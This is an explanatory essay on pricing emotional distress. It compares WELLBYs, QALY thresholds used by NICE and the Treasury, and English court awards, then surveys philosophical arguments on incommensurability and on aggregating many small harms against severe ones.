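The official figure of £13,000 hasn't changed since 2021, so analysts still have to adjust it for inflation. State of Life, a consultancy that uses the method, puts it at £15,300 in late 2024 (*Social impact made simpler*, 2024). The February 2026 edition of the Green Book refers readers to the supplementary guidance for the latest value. When an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, in June whether she planned to update that guidance, she cited the 2021 version and announced no new value (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026).

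### Is every step on the scale the same size?

Paying £13,000 for every point treats a step from 2 to 3 as equal to a step from 7 to 8. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, showed how much can depend on this assumption. For example, everyone in one town might score 6, while in another half the people score 2 and half score 9. Squaring each answer and dividing by 10 preserves the order of the answers and the two ends of the scale, but makes the steps larger toward the top.

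| Town | Answers | Average with equal steps | Average after relabeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | All 6 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| South | Half 2, half 9 | 5.5 | 4.25 |

North is happier on the first set of labels and South on the second. People's answers alone don't show which labels are right.

Bond and Lang's result is more general. Researchers often assume that happiness within each group follows a bell curve, and compare the averages. But if one group is more spread out, stretching the top of the scale raises its average by more. For a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, relabeling each happiness level *x* as e^(*cx*) gives an average of e^(*c*μ + *c*²σ²/2). Suppose one group has an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has an average of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 2. With *c* = 0.5, the new averages are about 22.8 and 25.8, so the second group now ranks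 higher. If the more spread-out group starts with the higher average, stretching the bottom of the scale reverses the ranking instead. Relabeling can reverse the ranking in one of these ways unless the spreads are exactly equal.

As with the patients' distress scores, the ranking would also be safe if one group had a larger share of people above every level. Bond and Lang don't think this is ever likely to be true. A survey couldn't easily confirm it either, because two people who both answer 6 may not be equally happy. Kaiser and Lepinteur found little sign that this last problem matters in practice. When they measured life satisfaction both in whole points and on a continuous scale, the results were nearly identical.

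Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) replied to Bond and Lang in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* Their work led to a test for whether relabeling the answers can reverse a particular result. For unemployment, a researcher checks whether it makes people more likely to score 0, then more likely to score 1 or below, and so on up the scale. If it does at every cutoff, no relabeling that keeps the order can make unemployment appear to increase happiness. The two towns fail this test because South has more people at both the bottom and the top.

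Even when a reversal is possible, the labels it requires may be far from how people use the scale. On Kaiser and Lepinteur's index of uneven spacing, the squared labels in the example score 0.19. The people they surveyed averaged 0.17, so that much unevenness is plausible. But the example assumes that everyone's steps grow toward the top. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that people depart from even spacing in largely individual ways, which should partly cancel out in an average. Also, about 95% of the published results that were significant at the 0.1% level remained significant at the 5% level under any relabeling that kept the order.

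Kaiser and Andrew Oswald used data from Britain, Germany and Australia to examine whether people who gave low scores later quit their jobs, left their partners, moved house or went to the hospital. According to The Unjournal's *Linear WELLBYs for Comparing Interventions* (2026), an AI-generated briefing for the workshop, a single feelings score predicted these actions better than income, education, employment and other standard variables combined, and the relationships were close to straight lines. If each step down in job satisfaction adds about the same amount to the chance of quitting, the simplest explanation is that the steps represent equal differences in feeling. But unequal steps could produce the same pattern if the chance of quitting doesn't rise evenly with unhappiness.

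The economist Miles Kimball argued at the workshop that the spacing of the scale is as much an ethical question as a technical one. Researchers could take the scale as people understand it and ask how much more a point should count for someone near the bottom. The Treasury already takes a position on this by using a flat £13,000, which gives a point the same value everywhere on the scale.

### Do two people mean the same by 6?

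People also use the scale differently. Suppose Ana always reports two points more than Ben would in the same situation. Their scores aren't comparable, but if both improve by the same amount, both scores rise equally, so the WELLBYs are still right. The problem is worse if Ana uses the whole scale and Ben only uses 4 to 6. The same improvement might then raise Ana's score by five points and Ben's by one, and a program would appear to do five times as much good for Ana as for Ben.

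Within a randomized trial, differences in how people use the scale should be similar in the treated and untreated groups, so they don't bias the comparison between them. They can still distort a comparison between a therapy trial in Uganda and a cash program in Kenya, if people in the two places use the scale differently.

Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and colleagues have developed a way to correct for differences in how people use rating scales, using a panel of about 10,000 Americans. They add calibration questions that should have the same answer for everyone. Some show a circle and ask how dark it is from 0 to 100. Others describe a person's life and ask participants how satisfied they would be if it were their own. The researchers use the answers to estimate how far each person shifts or stretches the scale, then convert everyone's scores to a common scale.

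The researchers tested the correction by comparing people's ratings of their own height and weight with the real figures. With the correction, the correlation rose from 0.49 to 0.60 for height and from 0.23 to 0.51 for weight. Kaiser, who evaluated the paper for the workshop, considered this strong evidence of an improvement. He also saw a trade-off between the two kinds of question. People see much the same circle, but they may not rate its darkness the way they rate their lives. When they rate the stories, they may fill in missing details from their own circumstances, so a rich participant and a poor one may be judging different lives.

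The correction matters most when researchers convert well-being into money. On a 100-point scale, it changed the estimated effect of unemployment from −5.8 to −7.2 and the coefficient on log income from 3.65 to 5.93. The income coefficient rose by 62%, so each point of satisfaction is worth 38% less money. The ratio of the unemployment effect to the income coefficient falls by about a quarter. Heffetz and Kimball said at the workshop that the correction could change the price of unemployment by a factor of five, which is much more than these coefficients imply.

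A treatment could also change how people use the scale. Therapy might teach someone to rate the same life more highly. No control group can reveal this, because only the treated patients' standards have changed. Patients might also report feeling better to please the researchers. Kaiser said that researchers know nothing yet about how cash, therapy or bed nets affect scale use. Adding as few as two calibration questions to each trial would let them start finding out.

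### Where is life no better than death?

To compare distress with loss of life, analysts need to know the neutral point, the score at which an extra year of life has no value. The Treasury chose 1. A small British study had suggested 2, but the Treasury thought this too high because far more people score 2 or below than take their own lives. This is weak evidence, because miserable people may stay alive for their children, out of fear or because of their faith.

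Samuel Dupret of the Happier Lives Institute, a nonprofit that compares charities by their effect on well-being, collected other estimates, several of them unpublished. The last column below shows how many WELLBYs each estimate implies for saving someone who then lives 40 more years at a satisfaction of 5.

| What researchers asked about | Participants | Neutral point | WELLBYs from 40 years at 5 |
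|---|---|---|---|
| When life is worse than dying | 70, Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 | 178 |
| When life is no longer worth living | 79, UK | 1.26 | 150 |
| Trading length of life for quality | 75, UK | 2.00 | 120 |
| Policies that save people from dying | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.39 | 104 |
| Where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance | 128, UK | 5.30 | −12 |
| The lowest acceptable level for living another year | 101, probably UK | 6.05 | −42 |

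The two highest estimates imply that saving this person's life does harm, which few people would accept. They probably reflect the wording, because a life can be less than satisfying and still be well worth living. Even among the other four estimates, the value of saving a life varies by a factor of 1.7.

The £13,000 price is less sensitive to the neutral point. Moving that point from 1 to 2 would raise the Treasury's lower figure from about £10,000 to £11,700 and the midpoint to about £13,800. When a program affects only how people feel, analysts don't need the neutral point, because they can use the change in scores alone. They do need it if some people might die sooner, as could happen if a chatbot's gentle wording delayed a cancer scan.

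### Comparing programs in WELLBYs

The Unjournal's workshop tested these ideas on a practical choice between donating $100,000 to StrongMinds, which provides group therapy for depression in Africa, and donating it to a program that gives children medicine to prevent malaria. The Happier Lives Institute had estimated in 2024 that StrongMinds produces about 40 WELLBYs per $1,000. GiveWell, which also evaluates charities, had been skeptical of the institute's earlier analysis. Most therapy trials measure symptoms of depression, so analysts must convert these into life satisfaction. They must also guess how long the benefit lasts.

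The participants didn't settle the choice. Peter Hickman of Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, said the organization had no standard value for a unit of well-being and admitted this could be a blind spot. He worried most that patients would tell researchers what the researchers wanted to hear. Matt Lerner of Founders Pledge, which advises donors, cared less about exact values than about whether one program was ten or a hundred times better than another. He said his team's estimates differed from the Happier Lives Institute's by at most a factor of two to five.

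Only nine of about 27 participants completed the follow-up survey reported in The Unjournal's *Post-Workshop Survey Results* (2026), so their views may not be typical. One regretted that the group never reached the considerations that would decide where money goes. Another said that the neutral point and the spacing of the scale could shift funding the most, but that they got less time than differences in scale use because there was less research to discuss. Hickman arrived thinking one DALY was worth 10 WELLBYs and left thinking 4 to 7 was a better starting point. The Treasury's figure of 7 WELLBYs per QALY is at the top of that range.

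Kaiser, who chairs the Happier Lives Institute's board but was speaking for himself, argued that QALYs, DALYs and income face much the same doubts but draw less concern because they are older. Michael Plant of the same institute thought WELLBYs worked well for comparing ways to improve people's lives, but had no solution for weighing those improvements against saving lives. Heffetz hopes that well-being measures will eventually be reliable enough to automate such decisions. For now, he would use them alongside human judgment, which has biases of its own.

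## Do the methods give the same answer for the same distress?

Suppose an adult in England has moderate anxiety and low mood for a year and then recovers completely. A court, NICE and the Treasury would each put a different price on that year. The highest figure below is 13 times the lowest non-zero figure.

### A year of moderate anxiety and low mood

For the court's figure, we assume that someone's negligence caused the illness and that a psychiatrist has diagnosed it, since without a diagnosis the award would be zero. *Roberta Ghiotto v Hawkwell House Hotel Limited* (Employment Tribunals, 2026) summarizes the grades of psychiatric damage. A moderate case has a substantial effect on daily life but a generally good outlook, while the lowest grade is for illnesses that pass much sooner, for example within a few months. A year-long illness is therefore probably moderate, which in the current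 edition of the Guidelines means an estimated £7,700 to £25,000. Because the person recovered, a judge might choose a figure near the bottom of that range or even in the grade below. For PTSD, according to Browne Jacobson, the "less severe" grade includes people who recover almost fully within one to two years.

The QALY figures are based on the assumption that the person would tick "moderately anxious or depressed" all year and has no other health problem. The England value set subtracts 0.104 for this, so the person loses 0.104 QALYs over the year. The 1990s set would subtract 0.152, which is probably too much. Biz and colleagues found an average cut of 37.5% for treatments that only improve quality of life, which would reduce 0.152 to 0.095. The England figure may be slightly high too, because Cheng and colleagues found that people without any severe problems scored 0.013 higher on the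 new UK set than on the England one, mainly because of the questions on pain and on anxiety or depression.

The WELLBY figure is based on an assumed drop in life satisfaction of 0.5 to 2 points for the year. This range is a judgment. It includes the average drop of 0.7 points associated with losing a job or a spouse. The top of the range is below the three-point gap in HM Treasury's discussion paper between people with no health problems (about 8 on average) and people in very bad health (about 5).

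| Method | Loss | Price of one unit | Value of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court, moderate grade | Diagnosed illness | None | £7,700–£25,000 |
| Court, less severe grade | Diagnosed illness | None | £2,000–£7,700 |
| Court, no diagnosis | Distress only | None | £0 |
| QALY, NICE threshold | 0.104 QALYs | £25,000–£35,000 | £2,600–£3,640 |
| QALY, Treasury value | 0.104 QALYs | £70,158 | £7,300 |
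| WELLBY | 0.5–2 points for a year | £13,000 | £6,500–£26,000 |

Some of the gap arises because the methods describe the person differently. A judge would expect a moderate illness to disrupt daily life, but the QALY rows are for someone with no trouble with work or housework. If the illness also caused severe problems with usual activities, the QALY loss would more than double, putting the NICE figure above £5,000 and the Treasury figure above £15,000.

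The Treasury's values for a QALY and a WELLBY are also out of date, since they are in 2019 prices and the court brackets are recent. The insurance broker Marsh calculates that the last two editions of the Guidelines together raised awards by about 31%. State of Life has updated the WELLBY to £15,300, an increase of 18%. The same increase would bring the Treasury's QALY figure to about £8,600 and the WELLBY range to between £7,650 and £30,600. Comparing unadjusted amounts is an error, but a small one compared with the other differences.

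### Why the Treasury and NICE value a QALY differently

Even if the Treasury and NICE agree that the person lost 0.104 QALYs, the monetary values they assign to that loss can differ by a factor of two or more, because their prices per QALY measure different things.

The Treasury's price is based on willingness to pay. Researchers asked members of the public what they would pay to get back to normal health or to reduce a small risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk, they would together pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and the Treasury derives its value for a year in full health from such a figure.

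NICE has to consider opportunity cost, meaning what other patients lose when the NHS spends money on a new treatment. Suppose the NHS can gain a QALY for every £20,000 it spends on existing care. If it spends £60,000 on a drug that gains one QALY, other patients lose three. Funding the drug does more harm than good even if the public would pay £60,000 for a QALY, because the budget doesn't grow to match what people would pay.

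However, the threshold reflects policy choices as well as an estimate of what other patients lose. The government raised it in 2026 to give patients better access to medicines, and NICE says it is right for the government to decide how much to spend on health. NICE also accepts £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for treatments of ultra-rare diseases, because medicines for so few patients are hard to develop. At those prices, 0.104 QALYs would be worth £10,400 to £31,200. But a patient with a rare disease doesn't suffer more from the same anxiety than anyone else, so the threshold is a poor guide to how bad an experience is.

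Each price suits its purpose, but a government that uses both can end up gaining fewer QALYs for the same money. Other departments, including the Department for Transport, use the Treasury's value, so a road safety scheme that gained a QALY for £50,000 would look worthwhile, while a medicine that gained one for £40,000 would normally be too expensive.

### Compensation and prevention

A court estimates how much money would make up for a bad year that has already happened, while a public body usually estimates how much is worth paying to prevent one. The two amounts can differ even for one person with consistent preferences. The size of the difference can be calculated from the Treasury's equation, in which life satisfaction rises by 1.96 × ln(income).

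Take someone who earns £30,673, the average in 2019, and whose life satisfaction falls by one point for a year. The extra income *C* that would restore their satisfaction has to satisfy 1.96 × ln((30,673 + *C*)/30,673) = 1. This gives

*C* = 30,673 × (e^(1/1.96) − 1) ≈ £20,400.

The most they would pay to avoid the fall, *P*, is the sum that would itself lower their satisfaction by one point:

*P* = 30,673 × (1 − e^(−1/1.96)) ≈ £12,300.

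Compensating someone for a two-point fall in life satisfaction would take about £54,400, but the same person would pay only about £19,600 to avoid it. The amounts differ because people can't pay more than they have, and each pound they give up hurts more than the last, while each extra pound of compensation helps less. HM Treasury adds that people tend to mind losses more than they value equal gains, which would widen the gap. It still applies £13,000 to both gains and losses, partly because a single price is easier to use.

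So a court award can reasonably be higher than the amount a government would spend to prevent the same harm. But this doesn't confirm the court's figures. Although the moderate bracket includes both £12,300 and £20,400, judges took it from earlier awards, and its top is three times its bottom, so it would include many other guesses.

The methods also cover different things. Courts award lost earnings and the cost of treatment separately, so the bracket covers only the suffering and the lost enjoyment of life. The QALY covers five aspects of health. On the England value set, someone with moderate anxiety and no other problem scores 0.896, slightly above the English adult average of 0.885, because many adults have pain or difficulty walking. Life satisfaction can also reflect a strained marriage or lost friendships, so a WELLBY figure should often be higher than a QALY figure for the same illness.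 It can reflect lost pay too, so adding lost earnings to the WELLBY figure would risk counting them twice.

One gap between the Treasury's own figures has no such justification. The Treasury treats a QALY as 7 points of life satisfaction for a year, or 7 WELLBYs, so 0.104 QALYs is 0.73 WELLBYs. At £13,000 per WELLBY, the year's loss is valued at about £9,500, which is 30% more than the £7,300 for the same loss in QALYs. The gap exists because the Treasury set the WELLBY price midway between the figure it derived from the QALY and a higher one from a survey.

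### Attempts to connect court awards and health values

If juries and health economists value the same thing, we should be able to convert one set of figures into the other. Cohen and Miller tried this with more than 1,200 American jury awards for assaults and consumer-product injuries. They compared each award with the injury and the plaintiff's financial losses to work out the value of a statistical life that the awards implied. Roughly, if juries award $50,000 for an injury that takes away 2% of the value of a life, the implied value of the whole life is $2.5 million.

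Cohen and Miller's estimates of the value of a statistical life ran from about $1.4 million to $3.8 million, within the range other economists had found from the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. Individual damage awards varied a great deal but were predictable on average. Cohen and Miller concluded that a schedule of damages based on this value would make awards more certain without changing their overall level.

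The two estimates come to $35,000 and $95,000 a year when spread evenly over 40 remaining years of life. At those rates, the year of anxiety would be worth about $3,600 to $9,900 in the prices of the time. That is the same order of magnitude as the QALY figures in the table, which is some evidence that juries aren't choosing numbers at random. But estimates from wages vary so widely that falling within their range is a weak test. The cases also involved injuries and assaults, so the match is little evidence of what juries would award for distress alone.

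Karapanou and Visscher proposed using QALYs to set damages. The court would multiply the loss of health by its duration and by a fixed amount of money per QALY. Mental and physical injuries would be measured on the same scale. A person without a diagnosis could also receive damages if the law allowed the claim.

For the year of anxiety, this formula gives £7,300 at the Treasury's value, close to the bottom of the moderate bracket. The amounts no longer match for long illnesses. Severe anxiety for 40 years is a loss of 0.285 × 40, or 11.4 QALYs, which the Treasury would value at about £800,000 before discounting later years. The bracket for severe psychiatric damage ends at about £153,000, and even the bracket for tetraplegia ends at £533,720. Either courts greatly undercompensate people who suffer for decades, or the monetary value of a QALY is too high for damages. Even at NICE's lower limit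 of £25,000 per QALY, the figure would be £285,000.

Courts would therefore have to choose a price per QALY, and neither official price was designed for compensation. A defender of the proposal could say that courts already make this choice whenever they set an award, and that a published price would at least let people challenge it. Changes to the value set would be harder to defend. If a new set cut the measured loss by more than a third, as the latest one did for some treatments, people injured a month apart could receive very different sums for the same suffering.

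An average health value is also poorly suited to compensating a particular person. Under the "eggshell skull" rule, which the Employment Tribunals judgment describes, a wrongdoer must pay for the harm a vulnerable victim actually suffers, even if most people would have suffered less. A court could follow this rule by having the claimant complete the EQ-5D, but the value attached to the answers would still come from the general public. The questionnaire also has no question about humiliation.

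### One day of acute distress

The methods' results differ much more for short episodes. Suppose someone spends one day in extreme anxiety and is fine the next morning. On the England set, the loss is 0.289 ÷ 365, or about 0.0008 QALYs.

| Method | Assumption | Value of the day |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence claim | No physical or psychiatric injury | £0 |
| Whiplash tariff | Anxiety alongside a whiplash injury | £25–£145 extra |
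| Discrimination claim | Lower band for injury to feelings | £1,300–£12,600 |
| QALY, NICE threshold | Extreme anxiety for one day | £20–£28 |
| QALY, Treasury value | Extreme anxiety for one day | £56 |
| WELLBY, annual survey | No detectable change | £0 |
| WELLBY, in principle | Satisfaction 3 points lower for one day | £107 |

The legal results depend almost entirely on how the distress came about. Someone terrified by a near miss on the road gets nothing, but if the incident also strained their neck, the Ministry of Justice tariff adds at least £25 for the fear. For distress caused by discrimination at work, the lowest band in Clarke and Walker's guidance starts at £1,300, about 65 times the lower NICE figure. This band covers cases such as a single isolated act. The claimant must still prove that their feelings were hurt, and a tribunal could award less than the band's minimum for one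 day of distress.

Tribunals are supposed to base awards on the effect on the victim, not on the gravity of the act alone. But £1,300 a day would come to £474,500 a year, which is within the compensation bracket for tetraplegia, so it can't be a general price for a day of distress. Part of the award may be for hurt that returns whenever the victim remembers what happened. It probably also recognizes that someone wronged them, which QALYs and WELLBYs aren't designed to value.

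The QALY method has a different weakness. It assumes that a day in a health state is 1/3,650 as bad as the ten years that interviewers asked people about. It also caps the loss from any one day at 1.567 ÷ 365 QALYs, the figure for the worst state on the new UK set, with extreme problems on all five questions. That is worth £107 to £150 at NICE's threshold and about £300 at the Treasury's value. Many people would surely pay more than that to avoid a day of terror, if they could afford it.

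A small sum per person can still matter for an AI system with many users. If a chatbot caused a million people a day of extreme anxiety each, with no lasting illness, they could recover nothing for that distress under English negligence law. At NICE's threshold, it would be worth £20 million to £28 million.

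## Are some harms beyond pricing in principle?

Anyone who values a day of extreme anxiety for a million people at £20 million or more has to assume that such a day has a price, and that a million small sums add up to one large one. Some philosophers and legal scholars reject the first assumption, and others reject the second.

### Harms without a common unit

Two goods are incommensurable if no single scale measures both, but people may still be able to rank them. Most people would rather lose £50 than have panic attacks for a month, even if they can't say how many times worse the panic would be. Goods are incomparable if they can't be ranked at all. Gardbaum, in *Law, incommensurability, and expression*, likens the distinction to that between cardinal rankings, which show how much better one thing is than another, and ordinal rankings, which show only the order. Distress has no exact price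 if it is incommensurable with money, but if the two are incomparable, a decision-maker can't even say whether preventing the distress is better or worse than keeping the money.

The best-known argument that some options cannot be ranked comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who imagined someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Ruth Chang, another philosopher, later named it the small-improvement argument. It also applies to distress. Suppose Nadia's manager humiliated her for months. She can take her case to a public hearing, where she would have to relive the humiliation in front of strangers but might clear her name, or accept a private settlement of £20,000. After weeks of thought, she considers neither option better.

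1. The hearing is neither better nor worse for Nadia than £20,000.
2. A settlement of £20,100 is better than one of £20,000.
3. A settlement of £20,100 is still not better than the hearing, because an extra £100 doesn't settle the matter.
4. If the hearing and £20,000 were equally good, £20,100 would have to be better than the hearing.
5. So the hearing is not better than £20,000, not worse, and not equally good.

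If Nadia were choosing between a check and a bank transfer, each for £20,000, an extra £100 on either would decide it.

One reply is that step 1 is false because one option is better and Nadia doesn't know which. She can't foresee how the hearing will go or how she will feel about it in ten years. This is surely true of many hard choices, but someone who had been through both a hearing and a settlement might still be unable to name the exact sum that would make the two equally good.

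Another reply is that "better" is a vague word, like "bald". Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle the question. Likewise, it may be neither true nor false that £20,000 is better than the hearing. John Broome, the most influential defender of this reply, argued that vagueness and true incommensurability can't coexist, so we should give up incommensurability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, critics have found many counterexamples to the principle behind his argument. A simpler argument for the same reply is that everyone already accepts that words are vague, so we don't need anything more mysterious to explain these cases.

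Chang accepts the conclusion in step 5 but denies that the options are incomparable. In *The possibility of parity* (Chang 2002), she proposes a fourth relation, being "on a par". She thinks Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par in creativity, since neither was more creative but their work was too different for them to be exactly equal. To show that such pairs are comparable, she starts from a clear case and changes it gradually. A settlement of £1 is clearly worse than the hearing, so the two are comparable. If adding a pound can never make a comparable pair incomparable, the hearing must also be comparable with £2, £3 and eventually £20,000.

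Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that Chang's argument resembles an ancient puzzle about heaps. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, but it would be a mistake to conclude that a single grain is a heap. If "comparable" is vague in the same way, Chang's argument fails for the same reason.

The debate remains open, but it matters less for a decision-maker than it might seem. Nadia would refuse £500 and accept £500,000, so her choice has limits whichever view is correct. If a survey asked for an exact figure, she might say £25,000, and the researchers would not learn that £15,000 or £60,000 would have seemed just as reasonable to her. Time trade-off interviews may have the same problem. If ten years of severe anxiety are neither better nor worse than any period of six to eight healthy years, the interviewer should record a range from 0.6 to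 0.8 rather than a single value of 0.7.

### Does a price misrepresent the harm?

Some critics object to pricing even where people could agree on a price. Raz imagines someone being offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would find the offer insulting, and Raz thinks that refusing to treat companionship as exchangeable for money is part of having that kind of relationship. He thinks people who would make the trade are living a different kind of life, but he doesn't claim that companionship is worth more than any sum.

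Elizabeth Anderson argues more generally that people value different things in different ways, not just in different amounts. If someone could save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship, they would ask what they owe to each person, not which one has more value. Anderson thinks that when comparing the overall value of two goods serves no practical purpose, there is no fact about which is better. Chang replies that people sometimes have to compare such goods, and that two goods can be comparable without sharing any valuable property. A clinic with one free therapy place has a practical reason to compare a grieving widow with a humiliated worker, even if it owes something to both.

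Courts award money even for harms that may have no equivalent in money. Radin (1993), in *Compensation and Commensurability*, distinguishes two ways to understand these awards. On the first view, a person who loses an arm and receives $100,000 has in effect sold the arm, and a correct award would leave them indifferent between having the arm and having the money. On the second, the award is redress. It shows victims that society takes their rights seriously, and it makes the wrongdoer give up something important. Radin argues that money is the only important thing a company can give up.

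American law contains traces of both interpretations. The Second Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the law on civil wrongs, holds that "a sum of money is not the equivalent of peace of mind." But it also describes a rough correspondence between the award and the suffering. If Radin's second interpretation is right, a court could award Nadia £20,000 without implying that her humiliation was worth that much, and nobody should reuse the sum as a price for humiliation.

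Radin also offers a different explanation for why people don't buy insurance against pain and suffering. Buying it might mean treating their own pain as a commodity, and they may reject that idea. Avraham's experiments count somewhat against this. If people found the idea degrading, many should have insured only their financial losses, but few did. Radin also worries that official schedules of awards could gradually lead people to see suffering as something with a price, though she admits she doesn't know how to find out whether this would happen.

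The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law* (1994) that people value things in ways that don't reduce to a single larger value, and that they don't assess goods along a single metric. In one of his examples, someone who cancels lunch with a friend can't properly offer $20 to make up for it. An official who agreed with Sunstein could still study how a policy affects fear, illness and wages, but would have reason to report those effects separately rather than only as one total.

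In *Incommensurability, welfare economics, and the law*, Craswell denies that incommensurability undermines economic arguments about law, and points out that many criticisms of those arguments are about something else. The lunch example may be one of these. Offering a friend $20 is insulting because of what the offer communicates. A health service that uses £20 as a planning figure isn't making anyone an offer, so the insult may disappear even though the service is still setting a price. But if patients learn of the figure and take it as a statement of what their suffering is worth, the objection applies again.

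### What a choice reveals about a price

Defenders of pricing often reply that people trade distress against money all the time, even if they say otherwise. The lawyer Richard Epstein (1995), in *Are Values Incommensurable, or Is Utility the Ruler of the World?*, describes utility as what people want when they choose among the available alternatives. On this view, every choice implies an exchange rate between the things being chosen.

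Radin adapts an example from Raz to test this. A man takes a job that pays $100,000 more in a distant city, where he will have to live without his wife. The philosopher James Griffin would infer that the man values the money more than her company, while Raz would infer only that he took the job. When Radin tried such examples on law students, they split in much the same way, and she found no argument that changed their minds.

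Even if Griffin is right, the man's choice shows only that he values living with his wife at no more than $100,000. The value could be $90,000 or $5,000. If he had earlier turned down a similar job that paid $40,000 more, the value would lie between $40,000 and $100,000. But if a year later he turns down a job that pays $150,000 more, no single price fits all three choices. He may have changed his mind, the jobs may have differed in other ways, or he may never have had a stable price.

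Public bodies also make choices that no single price can explain. Suppose a council spends £1 million on counseling that spares 100 people a year of severe distress each. This implies that it values preventing each person's year of distress at £10,000 or more. It then rejects a second program that would do the same for £6,000 per person, even though it can afford it. If the two groups are alike, the same £1 million could have spared about 167 people instead of 100. That is a strong reason to compare decisions with one another, even for someone who thinks distress has no true price. But the council might have a good reason for the difference. For example, it may have caused the first group's distress.

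The reply therefore applies more strongly to a system that makes the same kind of choice millions of times. If a chatbot consistently accepts a delay of up to two days in giving test results to avoid a given amount of fear, its choices imply a rate of exchange between delay and fear. That rate describes the chatbot's policy on test results, but it doesn't show that the policy is right or that the same rate should apply when someone asks how a relative died.

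### Can many mild upsets outweigh one severe trauma?

If every harm has a price, the total price of enough mild upsets will exceed that of one person's lifelong trauma. This conclusion is hard to avoid, though many people reject it. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues that one death is less bad than some number of mutilations, which are less bad than some larger number of slightly milder injuries, and so on through broken ankles and sprained ankles to mild headaches. If each step is correct, and "less bad than" carries over from one step to the next, one death is less bad than some number of mild headaches.

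The same chain could lead from lifelong trauma, through years of depression and weeks of anxiety, to a bad afternoon. The number of people it requires depends on how many steps there are and how much each one multiplies the number of people. If there are seven steps and each multiplies the number by 20, one trauma is less bad than 1.28 billion bad afternoons. If each multiplies it by 100, the number is 100 trillion, far more than the number of people alive.

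To block a step in the chain, someone would have to say that a single case of some harm is worse than any number of cases of a slightly milder one. Norcross finds this very hard to believe, since it could mean that one death is worse than severe mutilation for everyone in the universe. He adds that most people already accept deaths for minor benefits. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many American lives, and its main drawback would be inconvenience, but few people think the government is obliged to impose one.

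Norcross (1998) gives another argument in *Great harms from small benefits grow*. One death is better than having five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, because about five of them would die. For each person, running that risk also seems better than having a day-long headache, so one death is better than five million such headaches.

Critics can answer that risks differ from certain harms. Nearly everyone exposed to the small risks of driving gets something in return, but a person who suffers lifelong trauma so that strangers can avoid a bad afternoon gets nothing. A related objection is that nobody can identify the victims of a higher speed limit in advance. Norcross replies that not knowing who will die doesn't make the deaths matter less. This reply is persuasive, but it doesn't settle whether it matters that the victims also stood to benefit.

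Larry Temkin accepts small steps like these but rejects the conclusion. In Stuart Rachels's example, a person compares two years of torture with four years of slightly milder pain, then compares those four years with eight years of still milder pain, and so on until the pain is no worse than a hangnail. Each step seems worse than the one before. Yet most people would prefer the hangnail, however long it lasted, to the torture. Temkin concludes that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

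Norcross doubts that anyone can judge the last comparison. With 24 doublings, the hangnail lasts more than 32 million years, and two years is as small a part of that as 2.6 minutes is of an 80-year life. Temkin's view also creates a practical problem. Suppose a million broken legs are worse than one death, and ten billion headaches are worse than the broken legs, yet the death is worse than the headaches. Someone who has to choose one of the three will always have a better option available, so there is no right choice.

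Parity could also break the chain. If two neighboring steps are on a par, the milder harm to more people isn't worse, so the conclusion doesn't follow. But the two steps would have to stay on a par however many people suffered the milder harm. Chang admits that this is generally implausible, since a large enough pay rise can make one of two careers better even if they were on a par before. However, she thinks it might be plausible in long chains like these.

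### Adding only the serious claims

T. M. Scanlon and other philosophers have defended a compromise in which some harms add up and others don't. In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) develops it into a procedure. A decision-maker finds the person with the most at stake, sets aside everyone whose claim is too weak by comparison, and adds up the remaining claims, weighted by their strength.

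To decide whether a claim is too weak to count against a stronger one, the decision-maker imagines being the person who makes it. Voorhoeve thinks that someone about to become paraplegic is allowed to use their own resources to prevent this instead of saving a stranger's life, so enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh one death. He thinks that avoiding a headache may not justify the same choice, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death. On this test, a year of severe depression might count against another person's lifelong trauma, but a bad afternoon would not.

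Many people seem to share these judgments. Voorhoeve cites an online survey of 532 people in which about 64% said that enough cases of paraplegia could take priority over one life but that no number of headaches could. Only 4% said both could. Most participants were philosophy students or on a philosophy mailing list, so the public may think differently. But Oregon officials provoked public outrage in 1990 when they ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness and put capping teeth ahead of treating fatal appendicitis.

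The main objection is that adding an option can change the decision even if nobody chooses that option. Suppose a thousand cases of paraplegia outweigh one death, and a billion lost fingers outweigh a thousand cases of paraplegia, but a lost finger is too minor to count against a death. A decision-maker who can prevent either the paraplegia or the lost fingers, but not both, should prevent the lost fingers. If it also becomes possible to save the one life instead, the fingers no longer count, and the decision-maker should prevent the paraplegia.

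Voorhoeve replies that promises can have the same effect. Someone who has promised a friend the use of their spare room may keep it empty until he asks to stay. Once he asks, they may no longer keep it empty, but they may give it to an asylum seeker instead. The comparison shows that such a pattern can be reasonable, though a promise is made to a particular person and the patients in the example have no such agreement. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve's view still has unsolved problems because it can require circular choices. When the harms are compared two at a time, preventing paraplegia takes priority over preventing death, saving fingers takes priority over preventing paraplegia, and preventing death takes priority over saving fingers.

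Daniel Hausman also objects that health services spend money on minor ailments and the public doesn't seem to mind. Voorhoeve answers that some minor ailments turn into serious ones. The same point matters for distress, because the average can be mild even when a few people suffer severely. If a policy mildly upsets a million people and one in 10,000 of them develops severe depression, the policy creates 100 serious claims that the decision-maker should count.

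### What each view permits

These views lead to different instructions for someone who has to make a decision about distress:

| View | What a decision-maker may do |
|---|---|
| Distress has an exact price, but nobody knows it | Use an estimate and try to improve it |
| "Better" is vague | Choose a price within the unclear range |
| The options are on a par | Rank clear cases and choose either option in the others |
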